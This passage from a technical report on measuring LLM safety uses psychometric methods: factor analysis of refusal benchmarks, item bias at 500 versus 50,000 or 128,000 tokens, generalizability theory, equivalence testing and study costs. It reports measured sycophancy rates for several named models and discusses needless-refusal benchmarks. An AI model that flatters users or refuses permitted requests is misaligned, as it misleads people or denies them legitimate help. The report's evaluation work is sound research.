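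The same study compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. Closed models passed 78% of items on average and open models passed 51%, but no item had DIF at the strict cut-off, even when models were matched on a single trait. Two groups can therefore differ widely in score with little detectable DIF.

### Standard and contextual requests

The estimated correlation between the standard and contextual traits was 0.785. This is the study's closest result to a comparison of input lengths, because contextual items include more text. If the traits follow a normal distribution, a model one standard deviation above average on standard requests would, on average, be 0.785 standard deviations above average on contextual ones, with a 95% range of −0.4 to 2.0. For two models picked at random, the one that is safer on standard requests would be less safe on contextual requests about 21% of the time.

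We cannot attribute this imperfect correlation to length, because the two sets contain different requests and the scenario may make a request more specific, more plausible or harder to recognise as harmful. The researchers did not add neutral text to the standard items or vary the length of the scenarios. The result suggests that putting a request in context can change which models seem safest, but we would need a matched design to find out how much of the change is due to length.

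### One dominant factor in a multilingual test

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of languages provided the multi-group model described earlier, concluded in May 2026 that safety on MultiJail could, by contrast, be treated as one trait. Before fitting that model, they ran a factor analysis on responses to the benchmark's harmful prompts. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, well above their required ratio of 3. On XSafety, their second benchmark, the ratio was only 3.31, which they describe as borderline evidence.

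The researchers also looked for smaller traits specific to one type of harm. If such traits existed, responses to two prompts about weapons, for example, would still be correlated after accounting for the general trait. The average leftover correlation was 0.027 within harm categories and 0.004 between them. Both are far below 0.2, the usual warning level.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the dominant factor as evidence that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. The factor analysis alone does not support that, because it describes differences between models, not what happens inside one. A developer that carefully trains a model to refuse requests about weapons may do the same for requests about theft. The two kinds of refusal would then be correlated across models even if each model had learned them separately.

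Additional traits could have affected the study's DIF estimates. The researchers checked this and found that a prompt's language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in DIF. But the DIF was not all specific to single prompts, because in a further analysis they found two dimensions that explained 53% of the variation. One of these loosely separated languages with a lot of training data from those with little.

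### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the number of traits they find.

| | Language models | Items | Answers per item | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Harmful requests, harmless requests and factual questions | 1 | Two or three factors |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | Harmful requests and requests for copyrighted text | 1 | More than one trait |
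| Zhang and colleagues, MultiJail | 61 settings of 16 models | Harmful requests in ten languages | 10 | Ratio of 7.37 |
| Zhang and colleagues, XSafety | 53 settings | Safety prompts in ten languages | 1 | Ratio of 3.31 |

The studies also used different criteria. An eigenvalue ratio tests whether one factor is much larger than the next, while held-out prediction tests whether smaller factors improve predictions. The correlations between the three HarmBench traits give eigenvalues of 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The ratio of the first two is 3.9, above the threshold of 3. Without copyright, the ratio is 8.3. These ratios are based on whole traits, not single prompts, so they are not directly comparable with 7.37. But they show that a test can have one dominant factor even when more than one trait is needed to predict responses well.

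#### Item variety

A test with more kinds of items may measure more traits. MultiJail consists almost entirely of harmful requests, while the eight benchmarks also cover truthfulness and needless refusal. The HarmBench results support this explanation, since removing the copyright items brought the data much closer to the pattern a single trait would produce.

Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors, so variety of subject does not fully explain the separate factors. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar pattern with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared trait with predictions based on a separate trait for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen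 pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Separate traits raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for two capability benchmarks with the same label (such as two reasoning tests) and 0.032 for two safety benchmarks with the same label.

Pairing a refusal benchmark with one that tests needless refusal produced the largest gain, 0.062. The two benchmarks may still measure the same trait, because the shared-trait version assumes that a higher trait level improves results on both. It therefore cannot represent a strict model that does well on the first and badly on the second. Rivera and colleagues placed the two kinds of benchmark at opposite ends of a single factor.

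Scoring methods also affect the number of factors a study finds. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by a language model, predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A study comparing inputs of 500 and 50,000 tokens could therefore find an apparent second trait that came only from the scoring if it changed the judge or answer format between the two lengths.

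#### The pool of language models

Correlations between safety tests depend on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), seven language models seemed to show a trade-off between correctly judging harmless agent records to be safe and avoiding harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Parallel analysis of five measures from the 18 models found no factors, so Wang and colleagues made no claim about underlying traits.

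The mix of models in a pool can also make a test look more unified than it is. Suppose a quarter of the models belong to one family that scores two standard deviations below the rest in each of 18 harm categories. Scores in different categories are uncorrelated within that family and among the other models. The gap between the two groups alone would give every pair of categories a correlation of 0.43 and produce an eigenvalue ratio of 14.5.

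Something like this may have happened with MultiJail. Grok accounted for 16 of the 61 configurations, and the eight non-reasoning Grok configurations had an average trait level of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole pool. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much the ratio of 7.37 depends on that gap. The pools in the other two studies included many more developers, so a single family probably had less influence on their results.

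#### Repeated answers

A common factor is easier to see with several answers per item, as in the simulation that led Zhang and colleagues to use ten. The MultiJail ratio is based on ten answers per prompt and the XSafety ratio on one, which could explain part of the gap between them. The benchmarks also differ in prompts, languages and models. Recalculating the MultiJail ratio from one answer per prompt would isolate the effect of the extra answers.

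Noise is a less convincing explanation for the other two studies' results. Random variation in answers would not consistently follow HarmBench's item types or improve predictions of hidden responses. Rivera and colleagues also based each trait estimate on at least 200 items, which averages out much of the noise in single answers.

#### Settings counted as separate test-takers

Counting 61 settings of 16 base models as separate test-takers probably did not raise the MultiJail eigenvalue ratio much. If every base model appeared four times with identical results, the correlations between items would be the same as if it appeared once. The actual data were close to this, since 14 of the 16 base models had four settings each and their estimated trait levels hardly changed between settings.

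The eigenvalue ratio appears to rest on more evidence than it does. One unusual base model has far more influence among 16 than it would among 61 independent ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated their main analysis with one setting per base model and got almost the same ranking, but they did not report a new eigenvalue ratio. Resampling the base models would give an interval for the ratio.

### Choosing a matching score for a length study

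None of these studies varied input length, so an analyst would have to check how many traits the test measures at 500 tokens and again at 50,000. Results on long inputs could depend on an additional trait that hardly affects results on short ones, such as the ability to find a request in a document. The test would then fail configural invariance, and no choice of matching score would make the two sets of results fully comparable.

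If the same traits appear at both lengths, matching on a subscore for each trait is safer than matching on the total, but the subscores are noisier. Splitting 90 similar items into three groups of 30 makes the chance error in each percentage score about 1.7 times as large. That noise can create false DIF if models are less safe on average at 50,000 tokens, because equal observed scores then correspond to different trait levels, as in the earlier prediction example. An analyst who wants to match on subscores needs to add items of each type.

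## What a failure of invariance says about safety as a stable trait

Suppose a study gives the same models the same requests at 500 and 50,000 tokens and finds differential item functioning (DIF) on many items. This finding has at least four possible explanations: the test may be a flawed measure of one trait, safety at the two lengths may be separate traits, each model may have a stable profile of responses to different conditions, or the safety score may be a useful index that does not measure an underlying trait. DIF alone therefore does not show that safety is not a stable property of a model.

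### One trait and a flawed test

A test can have DIF even if the trait it measures is real. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it correlates with other attributes. Neither condition requires invariance. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high on carpet still responds to a person's weight.

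Stewart and colleagues apply this definition to safety tests. They argue that a tendency to refuse harmful requests could at least exist, because an identifiable training process produces it. If so, a model may have the same tendency at both lengths, while the 50,000-token test adds other influences on the score, such as requests the model misses, documents that make a request look authorised, and errors by the judge.

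A test can give consistent results and still miss real differences between models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model the same 300 questions about its own behaviour 30 times. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' responses was only 0.09. For guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, the correlation was −0.14. Yet human raters and judge models largely agreed on which models were more guarded (a correlation of 0.63), so the questionnaire missed a real difference in how cautious the models were.

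If a flawed test causes the DIF, repairing the test should reduce the DIF. Suppose the correlation between models' trait levels at 500 and 50,000 tokens is 0.7 after allowing for noise. The evaluator then corrects the judge's errors at each length and replaces the items whose requests models often miss. If the correlation rises close to 1, a single trait is a good explanation. If it stays at 0.7, someone could still blame an undiscovered flaw, so evaluators should list the suspected flaws before starting repairs.

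### Separate traits for the two lengths

Both tests may also be valid but measure different things. A model may need different training to refuse a harmful request in a single message than to notice where a 200-message conversation is heading. If so, training a model only on single messages could strengthen the first tendency and leave the second unchanged.

In that case, items would agree well with each other at each length, but trait levels at the two lengths would correlate weakly even after repairing the test and correcting for noise.

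Training experiments would be stronger evidence than correlations. If one kind of training improved only the 500-token results and another improved only the 50,000-token results, the traits would probably be separate. In the LongSafetyBench experiments described earlier, however, safety training without the long documents produced more than 60% of the gain from training with them. This counts against fully separate traits, at least in the two small models tested.

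Tests at more than two lengths would also help show whether behaviour changes gradually or abruptly. If the correlation is 0.9 between 500 and 5,000 tokens, 0.9 between 5,000 and 50,000, and 0.8 between 500 and 50,000, behaviour changes gradually, and any boundary between a "short-input trait" and a "long-input trait" would be arbitrary. Correlations of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5 would suggest a real break somewhere between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens.

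### A stable profile of conditional dispositions

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In a 1968 book, Walter Mischel argued that behaviour depends heavily on the situation, and that correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations were usually no higher than about 0.3. Defenders of traits replied that single actions are noisy and that averages are much more consistent. If any two actions correlate at 0.3, the averages of two sets of 20 actions correlate at 0.90.

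Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, tried to reconcile stable personalities with variable behaviour. They assumed that people differ in which beliefs, feelings and goals come to mind most easily, and in how these interact with each other and with features of a situation. As a result, each person has their own pattern of if-then responses. One child might become aggressive when other children tease him but obey when an adult warns him, while another child does the reverse. A textbook chapter, *Rotter and Mischel*, describes two kinds of consistency in this theory, one in what a person is like in general and the other in how that person's behaviour varies across situations.

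A language model could have this kind of profile, such as "refuses if the request is explicit and recent". The percentages in the table are invented and show how often two models respond safely to harmful requests in 50,000-token inputs.

| Model | Explicit request at the end | Explicit request at the start | Disguised request at the end | Disguised request at the start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
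| D | 95 | 90 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| E | 95 | 40 | 90 | 35 | 65 |

The models have the same average, but D's responses depend mostly on whether the request is explicit, and E's on where it appears in the input. The token count alone would not explain E's behaviour, because at 50,000 tokens E gives 92.5% safe responses when the request comes at the end. Researchers who always put the request at the start would conclude that E is unsafe at that length.

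The pattern supports this explanation only if it recurs. An evaluator could estimate each model's profile from half of the requests and use it to predict the responses to the other half. A profile with enough conditions can fit any set of past results, so only its predictions count as evidence. Those predictions should also be more accurate than ones based only on the model's average and the input length.

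Latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, offers a way to measure how much of a score is stable. It divides a score into three parts:

score = trait + deviation in this situation + measurement error

Consistency is the share of the variance that comes from the trait, and specificity is the share that comes from the deviation. If scores at 50,000 tokens have a variance of 100, with 50 from the trait, 30 from the deviation and 20 from error, consistency is 0.5 and specificity is 0.3. Their sum, 0.8, is the reliability.

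In studies of people, a deviation from someone's trait level often reflects a passing mood or event that researchers cannot recreate. An evaluator can recreate a 50,000-token input repeatedly and check whether a model's deviation comes back. If a model is less safe at that length than its overall trait level predicts, and the same happens with a new set of documents, the deviation is part of the model's profile. If the deviation disappears with the new documents, the original ones were probably responsible.

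### A useful index without a trait

Some useful measures have no single cause behind them. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel, and we can use it without assuming that one hidden quantity determines them all. A safety score could likewise summarise how often a model fails on a chosen set of requests. It would then make no sense to ask whether the score measures the same trait at 500 and 50,000 tokens, because it would not measure a trait at either length.

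Stewart and colleagues accept that a score that combines separate behaviours can still rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. They add that such a score cannot show which model is safer in a particular respect. Hathcoat distinguishes questions about what exists from questions about what we can know and how we can justify it. Someone who uses a safety score as an index can leave open whether a trait exists, but still has to justify what they infer from the score.

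The weights also need a justification, because they can decide which model comes first. Suppose one model scores 90 at 500 tokens and 50 at 50,000, and another scores 80 and 75. If 80% of real requests are 500 tokens long and the rest are 50,000, the models' weighted averages are 82 and 79. If the proportions are reversed, the averages are 58 and 76. Each ranking is right for a use with that mix of lengths.

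An index would be the best explanation if no small set of traits or conditions could predict held-out responses, but the total score still predicted something outside the test, such as the rate of confirmed incidents in use. Agreement among the items would not be enough. The questionnaire that Contreras tested had very consistent items, but its scores provided little information about behaviour.

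### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to measure how much scores depend on test conditions. It divides the variation in scores among its sources, which in a length study are the models, the items, the lengths, and the interactions between them.

A model-by-length interaction means that some models lose more than others at 50,000 tokens. An item-by-length interaction means that some items become harder relative to others, which is differential item functioning (DIF). A model-by-item interaction means that some models do unusually well or badly on particular requests at both lengths. The remaining variation combines the three-way interaction and chance.

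The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects general differences between them:

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mi/n_i + σ²_ml/n_l + σ²_r/(n_i × n_l))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mi the model-by-item interaction, σ²_ml the model-by-length interaction and σ²_r the remaining variance. The test has n_i items at each of n_l lengths. G is 1 if the differences between the models' average scores would be the same on any similar set of items and lengths, and 0 if none of those differences would carry over.

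In the next invented example, each of four models has the same score at 500 tokens in both cases. The average at 50,000 tokens is also 55 in both cases, but different models have the high scores in the second case.

| Model | 500 tokens | 50,000 tokens, small interaction | 50,000 tokens, large interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 72 | 52 |
| X | 80 | 58 | 72 |
| Y | 70 | 52 | 38 |
| Z | 60 | 38 | 58 |
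| Average | 75 | 55 | 55 |

If each score averages enough items, the two terms with n_i are close to zero. With two lengths, σ²_m is then the covariance between the two columns of scores, and σ²_ml is half the variance of the models' drops. When the interaction is small, the drops are 18, 22, 18 and 22 points, so σ²_ml is 2.7. The covariance is 180, so G is 180/(180 + 2.7/2), or 0.99. When the interaction is large, the drops are 38, 8, 32 and 2 points, so σ²_ml is 156. The covariance is 26.7, so G is 26.7/(26.7 + 156/2), or 0.25.

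Testing at more lengths would raise the G of 0.25, but adding items would not, because the item terms are already near zero. If the interaction is as large at other lengths, a test at eight lengths would have a G of 26.7/(26.7 + 156/8), or 0.58. Repeating each question generally raises G only slightly, because repetition reduces only chance variation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

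These calculations treat the two lengths as a sample of all the lengths that matter. A developer who cares only about 500 and 50,000 tokens, and gives them equal weight, can use the average of the two scores. The interaction does not count as error for that purpose, and the average is almost perfectly reliable in both cases.

G also ignores any loss that all models share. That is reasonable for ranking models but not for applying a pass mark. A related coefficient for pass marks also counts the variation between lengths as error. In the case with the small interaction, this coefficient is 0.64, while G is 0.99.

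G measures how much models' rankings depend on length, and the four explanations differ over why they do. A low G does not show that a test lacks invariance. If models change rank because their own tendencies change, G can be low even though every item works the same way at both lengths. A test could also have severe DIF and a G near 1, because an item that is harder at one length affects every model's score, so the item-by-length interaction does not appear in the formula.

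### The scaffolding study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied generalizability theory to safety scores. The study varied the scaffold around a model, not the length of the input. Six models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise the answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

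Gringras summarised an earlier version of the results in a post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. With 62,808 responses, G for a combined safety score was 0.000 (95% interval 0 to 0.752). Gringras concluded that no combined score from these data had any reliability, and that reporting separate results was "a mathematical necessity".

The paper's October 2026 revision weakened that conclusion. After exclusions, it analysed 60,112 responses and gave a G of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that were listed under Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier data, only 6.0% of the answers listed under Gemini were non-sycophantic when the questions were asked directly, the lowest rate of the six models. Gemini 3 Pro itself was right on 93.5% of the bias and truthfulness questions. Mixing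 two models under one name therefore probably exaggerated how much the ranking depended on the benchmark.

Gringras calculated the new coefficient, G, from the five models with complete data, and obtained its interval by drawing five models at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Each draw contains only about 3.4 different models on average, so one unusual model can change the result greatly. G exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws. Recalculating G gave 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini's incomplete results, and both intervals still started at zero. Tens of thousands of responses make each model's scores precise, but they don't make up for having so few models. The results are compatible with anything from a useless combined score to a very reliable one.

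Even a precise G coefficient would not have shown whether safety is stable across conditions. The largest source of variation in this analysis was the interaction between model and benchmark, at about 59% of the total random variance. Because the benchmarks measure different properties, a low G mostly reflects that a model can be unbiased and sycophantic at once. To learn about length, an evaluator would have to calculate G for one property, such as refusal, at several lengths.

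The results for individual benchmarks are more informative about the four explanations. The table gives the percentage of non-sycophantic answers to the same 500 questions, though GPT-5.2's figures cover slightly fewer questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
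| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

The average hardly changed, but Opus and Llama moved far in opposite directions. Refusals moved in a similar way when other researchers added padding to agent tasks. This could mean that each model has its own if-then profile. But the range of scores also shrank, from 38 points to 16, so the questions may just distinguish less well between models. Gringras ran each scaffold only once on these questions, so we would need a second set of runs to tell whether the changes recur.

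An experiment with 200 multiple-choice questions on bias and truthfulness gives some support to the idea that the test is flawed. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options before it passed the sub-questions on. Opus gave 189 safe or correct answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce after Gringras put the options back. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models. Llama's score fell from 158 to 143 and did not recover when the options were restored.

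Robustness did not seem to be a general trait either. When Gringras replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and changed the scoring method, sycophancy scores rose by only 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 but by 32.9 for Opus. When instructions to check for bias became more forceful, however, GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points on the bias benchmark and Opus lost only 2.3. A model that is stable under one change in the test may be unstable under another, so we cannot tell from these results which models would be stable as inputs grow.

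Gringras also collected responses with more context but left them out of the main analysis. In an early pilot, DeepSeek using map-reduce correctly answered 33.3% of 57 truthfulness questions in the "short" condition and 69.7% of 66 in the "long" one. The samples are small and may not contain the same questions, so the difference is weak evidence about length.

Other studies found that rankings can stay stable despite large changes in scores. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models' cultural values and found that the order of the models held across roles and topics, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. They also describe a study of emotions and personality traits in nine models' writing across five contexts. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait. Neither study measured safety, but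 both are reasons not to treat a change in scores as proof that models lack stable differences.

### Whether comparisons require invariance

Some survey researchers think invariance is too strict a requirement. Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that invariance tests often fail because a group's average is near the end of the scale. The group's answers then have little room to vary, which changes the correlations between items even if everyone understands the questions in the same way.

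Suppose that with 500-token inputs, 90% of models pass one safety test item and 99% pass another. The correlation between the two items cannot exceed 0.30, however closely both reflect the same trait. If the pass rates with 50,000-token inputs are 50% and 60%, the correlation can be as high as 0.82. An analyst who compared the correlations might conclude that the items had changed their meaning, even though the models had only become less safe.

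Welzel and colleagues also argued that a measure can be validated by its correlations with other variables. In their field, this means testing whether a country's average score on a set of values correlates with other national characteristics, such as how democratic the country is. For a safety test, the equivalent would be a 50,000-token score that predicts incidents in use. On this view, DIF hardly matters if the score predicts those incidents well.

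Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that statistical models for categorical answers already account for the ends of a scale. The two-parameter model used in earlier sections is one of these. Under this model, weak correlations between very easy items are expected and are not a failure of invariance.

They also objected that links with other variables are informative only if the measures are comparable. Suppose a developer uses the same judge to score the test and to find incidents, and the judge overlooks harm in long documents. Models whose harmful responses the judge is most likely to miss will have high scores and few recorded incidents. The score will seem to predict safety, although both figures contain the same error. An outside check on a 50,000-token score therefore needs incidents that someone identified by another method.

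Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke made a different case against the requirement in 2023, arguing that group comparisons can be valid without full, partial or approximate invariance. DIF may be a real part of the difference between groups, so removing the items with DIF, or giving them no influence on the comparison, changes what the researcher is comparing.

This argument applies well to input length. If employees often paste long manuals into their requests, the items that become harder after an IT manual represent a real danger. Dropping them would make the test more invariant but less useful. Comparing safety scores at the two lengths is therefore sound, regardless of DIF, as long as the requests represent real use and the judge is equally accurate at both lengths.

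The scores alone cannot show whether the models became less likely to refuse requests they recognised or the requests became harder to recognise. A company choosing a model for work with long documents may not need to know which happened, but a developer trying to fix the problem does, because more refusal training will not help a model that fails to recognise the request.

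## Reporting and using scores when invariance fails

An evaluator who finds differential item functioning (DIF) between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens can still use the scores, but the conclusions they can draw depend on how much they will assume about the relation between the two lengths. The approaches range from partial invariance, which requires the strongest assumptions, to testing at the lengths people use, which requires the weakest.

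### Partial invariance

Under partial invariance, the analyst estimates separate parameters at each length for the items that shifted and keeps the other items' parameters equal across lengths. The stable items then serve as anchors for comparing average trait levels. *Psychometric properties of the Dresden Body Image Questionnaire* credits the idea to Byrne and colleagues and describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst removes the equality constraint that worsens the fit most, refits the statistical model and repeats this as needed.

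Such a search improves the fit even when it frees the wrong items, so some researchers restrict it in advance. *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions*, which compares Chilean and Ecuadorian students, freed an item only if at least two of three sources supported doing so: fit statistics, separate DIF tests, and a reason in the item's content or context. It also kept at least two items per trait constrained. *The GAB-A*, a study of gender stereotypes among adolescents, required 80% of items to stay constrained. For a 20-item safety test that measures one trait, these minimums would be 2 and 16 items, so there is no agreed convention for how many are enough.

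Partial invariance is defensible when the evaluator can identify what changed in the freed items, such as an official-looking manual, and chose the anchors before seeing any responses. It fails if long documents make every item harder.

### Linking through anchor items

Linking produces a table that converts scores on one test into scores on another. For example, *Establishing Crosswalks Between Common Measures of Burnout in US Physicians* matched a score of 27 on one exhaustion scale with a score of 7 on another. Two raters first checked that the scales covered the same construct, and the correlations between linked scales ranged from 0.76 to 0.80.

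Health researchers often have the same patients answer every questionnaire, which *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* describes as the strongest linking design. A patient's anxiety is the same whichever form they fill in, so any difference in scores comes from the forms. An evaluator who linked two input lengths this way would assume that each AI model is equally safe at both, and the conversion table would correct for any real loss of safety as if it were a difference between the tests. The evaluator has to link through anchor items instead to keep such a loss visible.

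The anchors don't all have to be perfectly stable. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links tests from different periods and requires the anchors to be stable only on average, so some can become harder if others become easier by a similar amount. The method also repeats the linking for many plausible sets of item parameters, so the final scores reflect uncertainty about the link.

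Another approach, described by Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017) in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, needs equal loadings but not equal intercepts. It splits the average item scores into a part that is proportional to the loadings and a remainder, and attributes only the first part to the trait. This would not correct for a stricter judge. If every item has the same loading and the judge takes one point off every response at 128,000 tokens, the method will attribute the whole point to a change in the trait.

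Linking is defensible if the anchors are credible and the two tests measure the same traits, but a linking table based on one generation of AI models may be wrong for the next. *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population?* addresses this problem in people by recalculating a table for two depression scales in a new sample. Evaluators could do the same with new models.

### Regression from short to long scores

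Regression can be used without invariance, as long as a new AI model's scores on short and long inputs are related in the same way as those of the models used to fit the line.

The line fitted earlier to the 16 models in *LongSafety* has a wide error band because the models' scores with documents vary around it with a standard deviation of about 15 points. More models would locate the line more precisely, but even with unlimited data the 95% band would extend about 29 points on either side. Narrowing it to 5 points on either side would require predictors that reduce the standard deviation to about 2.5 points.

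A developer can still use a band this wide to reject models. Suppose the developer requires a score of 60 with documents. A model that scores 40 on the instructions alone would almost certainly fail, because the top of its band is about 40. But even a model with a perfect score of 100 on the instructions alone could fail, because its band starts at about 31, so the developer could not approve any model without a long test.

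### Separate scores and direct tests

If anchors and predictions are both too weak, the evaluator can report a separate score for each length without converting one into the other. This assumes only that each test is sound at its own length. Salmani and Lewis similarly reported the safe rate at each depth of a conversation. Their results showed a decline starting at around depth 3 or 4, and a single average over the whole conversation would have hidden how early it began.

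Separate scores help a user only if one of the tested lengths is close to their own. In direct testing, the evaluator chooses lengths from records of real use, such as the coding sessions described earlier, and tests the model at those lengths. The evaluator then doesn't need to know how scores at different lengths are related, but the requests must still resemble real ones and the judge must be accurate at the lengths tested. Direct testing is the safest basis for a release decision, and its main drawback is cost.

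### Why "no significant difference" does not mean agreement

Suppose a developer gives one AI model 300 requests, each in a 1,000-token and a 128,000-token version, and collects ten responses to each version. The safety score is 82% at 1,000 tokens and 80% at 128,000. The drops on individual requests have a standard deviation of 35 points, so the standard error of the average drop is 35/√300, or 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a drop of 6. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a drop of 6 points.

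*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. Equivalence testing can distinguish between these explanations. Before looking at the data, the developer sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, here 5 points. The developer then tests whether the data rule out a drop of 5 points or more, and separately whether they rule out a rise of 5 points or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a practical guide to this procedure.

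Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same answer more quickly. In this example the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3, where a negative number is a rise, so the developer has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. The table shows what the result would be for the same two-point drop with other numbers of requests.

| Requests | 95% interval for the drop | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the drop | Equivalent within 5 points? |
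|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | −6.1 to 10.1 | No | −4.7 to 8.7 | No |
| 300 | −2.0 to 6.0 | No | −1.3 to 5.3 | No |
| 600 | −0.8 to 4.8 | No | −0.4 to 4.4 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes |

With 2,000 requests, the drop is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. With 75, even a drop of 8 points would not be significant. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) notes that ordinary significance tests can therefore reward small samples and imprecise measurement. An equivalence test removes that incentive because a developer with too little data cannot pass it.

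The margin depends on how serious a failure would be. A five-point drop may be tolerable from a score of 80%, but a drop from 99% to 94% means six times as many unsafe responses. For rare, serious failures, a developer could set the margin as a ratio instead. Drug regulators do this when they compare two versions of a medicine, and they require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, as Tomek and colleagues explain. Comparisons across input lengths also need both an upper and a lower limit, because a higher score at 128,000 tokens may mean that the model missed requests or that the judge became more lenient.

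Equivalent scores don't establish invariance, but the reasoning behind equivalence testing also applies to invariance tests. Analysts usually accept a level of invariance when a chi-square test finds no significant misfit, which may only mean that the sample was small. Jiang, Mai and Yuan describe an alternative that assumes the misfit exceeds a tolerable size and accepts invariance only if the data reject that assumption. The Mantel-Haenszel test for single items also has an equivalence version. It would suit the choice of anchors, because an item without significant DIF may just have too few responses.

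### What a study would cost

A study with 300 items and ten responses per item at each of four input lengths needs 12,000 responses and 507 million input tokens per AI model. The costs in the table are based on $10 per million input tokens, the price *Behold Mythos!* gives for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026.

| Input length (tokens) | Input tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | $30 |
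| 8,000 | 24 | $240 |
| 32,000 | 96 | $960 |
| 128,000 | 384 | $3,840 |
| Total | 507 | $5,070 |

Twenty models at that price would cost about $101,000, not counting the cost of the responses or any discount for repeated inputs. A judge that has to read the documents would roughly double the number of input tokens.

The 128,000-token versions account for three-quarters of the total, so dropping the shorter lengths saves little. The developer can estimate the average drop more precisely with the same number of tokens by testing more requests with fewer repeats. In the earlier example, the drops had a variance of 35², or 1,225. Suppose 160 of that comes from chance variation between repeated answers. With three answers per version instead of ten, the standard deviation rises only from 35 to 40 points. The developer could then test 1,000 requests, and the 90% interval for a two-point drop would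 run from about −0.1 to 4.1, inside the margin. A DIF analysis of individual items, however, still benefits from more repeats.

#### Using fewer, more informative items

To save more, an evaluator can keep only the items that reveal most about a model's trait level. Rivera and colleagues measured this with Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P the chance of a safe response. An item with a = 1.5 and P = 0.5 has an information value of 0.56, nine times that of an item with a = 0.5 and the same P. A saturated item, with P close to 1, contributes almost nothing.

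Rivera and colleagues used this measure to build a 25-item test for each of their three factors. A 25-item version of the length study would need about 42 million input tokens, or $423 per model. Rivera and colleagues also tried adaptive testing, which picks each item based on the model's earlier responses. About ten adaptive items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks, despite strong ceiling effects and large differences in item discrimination.

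Much of the saving comes simply from using fewer items. On models left out of the item selection, rankings from the 25-item test of refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.90 for 25 random items. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. The 25 chosen items had a typical error of about 4.7 points, which is small enough for ranking models that differ widely. But an error of that size at each length could hide a five-point drop or make one appear where there is none.

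Items chosen at 1,000 tokens may also be the wrong ones at 128,000. The table shows two invented items, both with a = 1.5, for a model with θ = 0.

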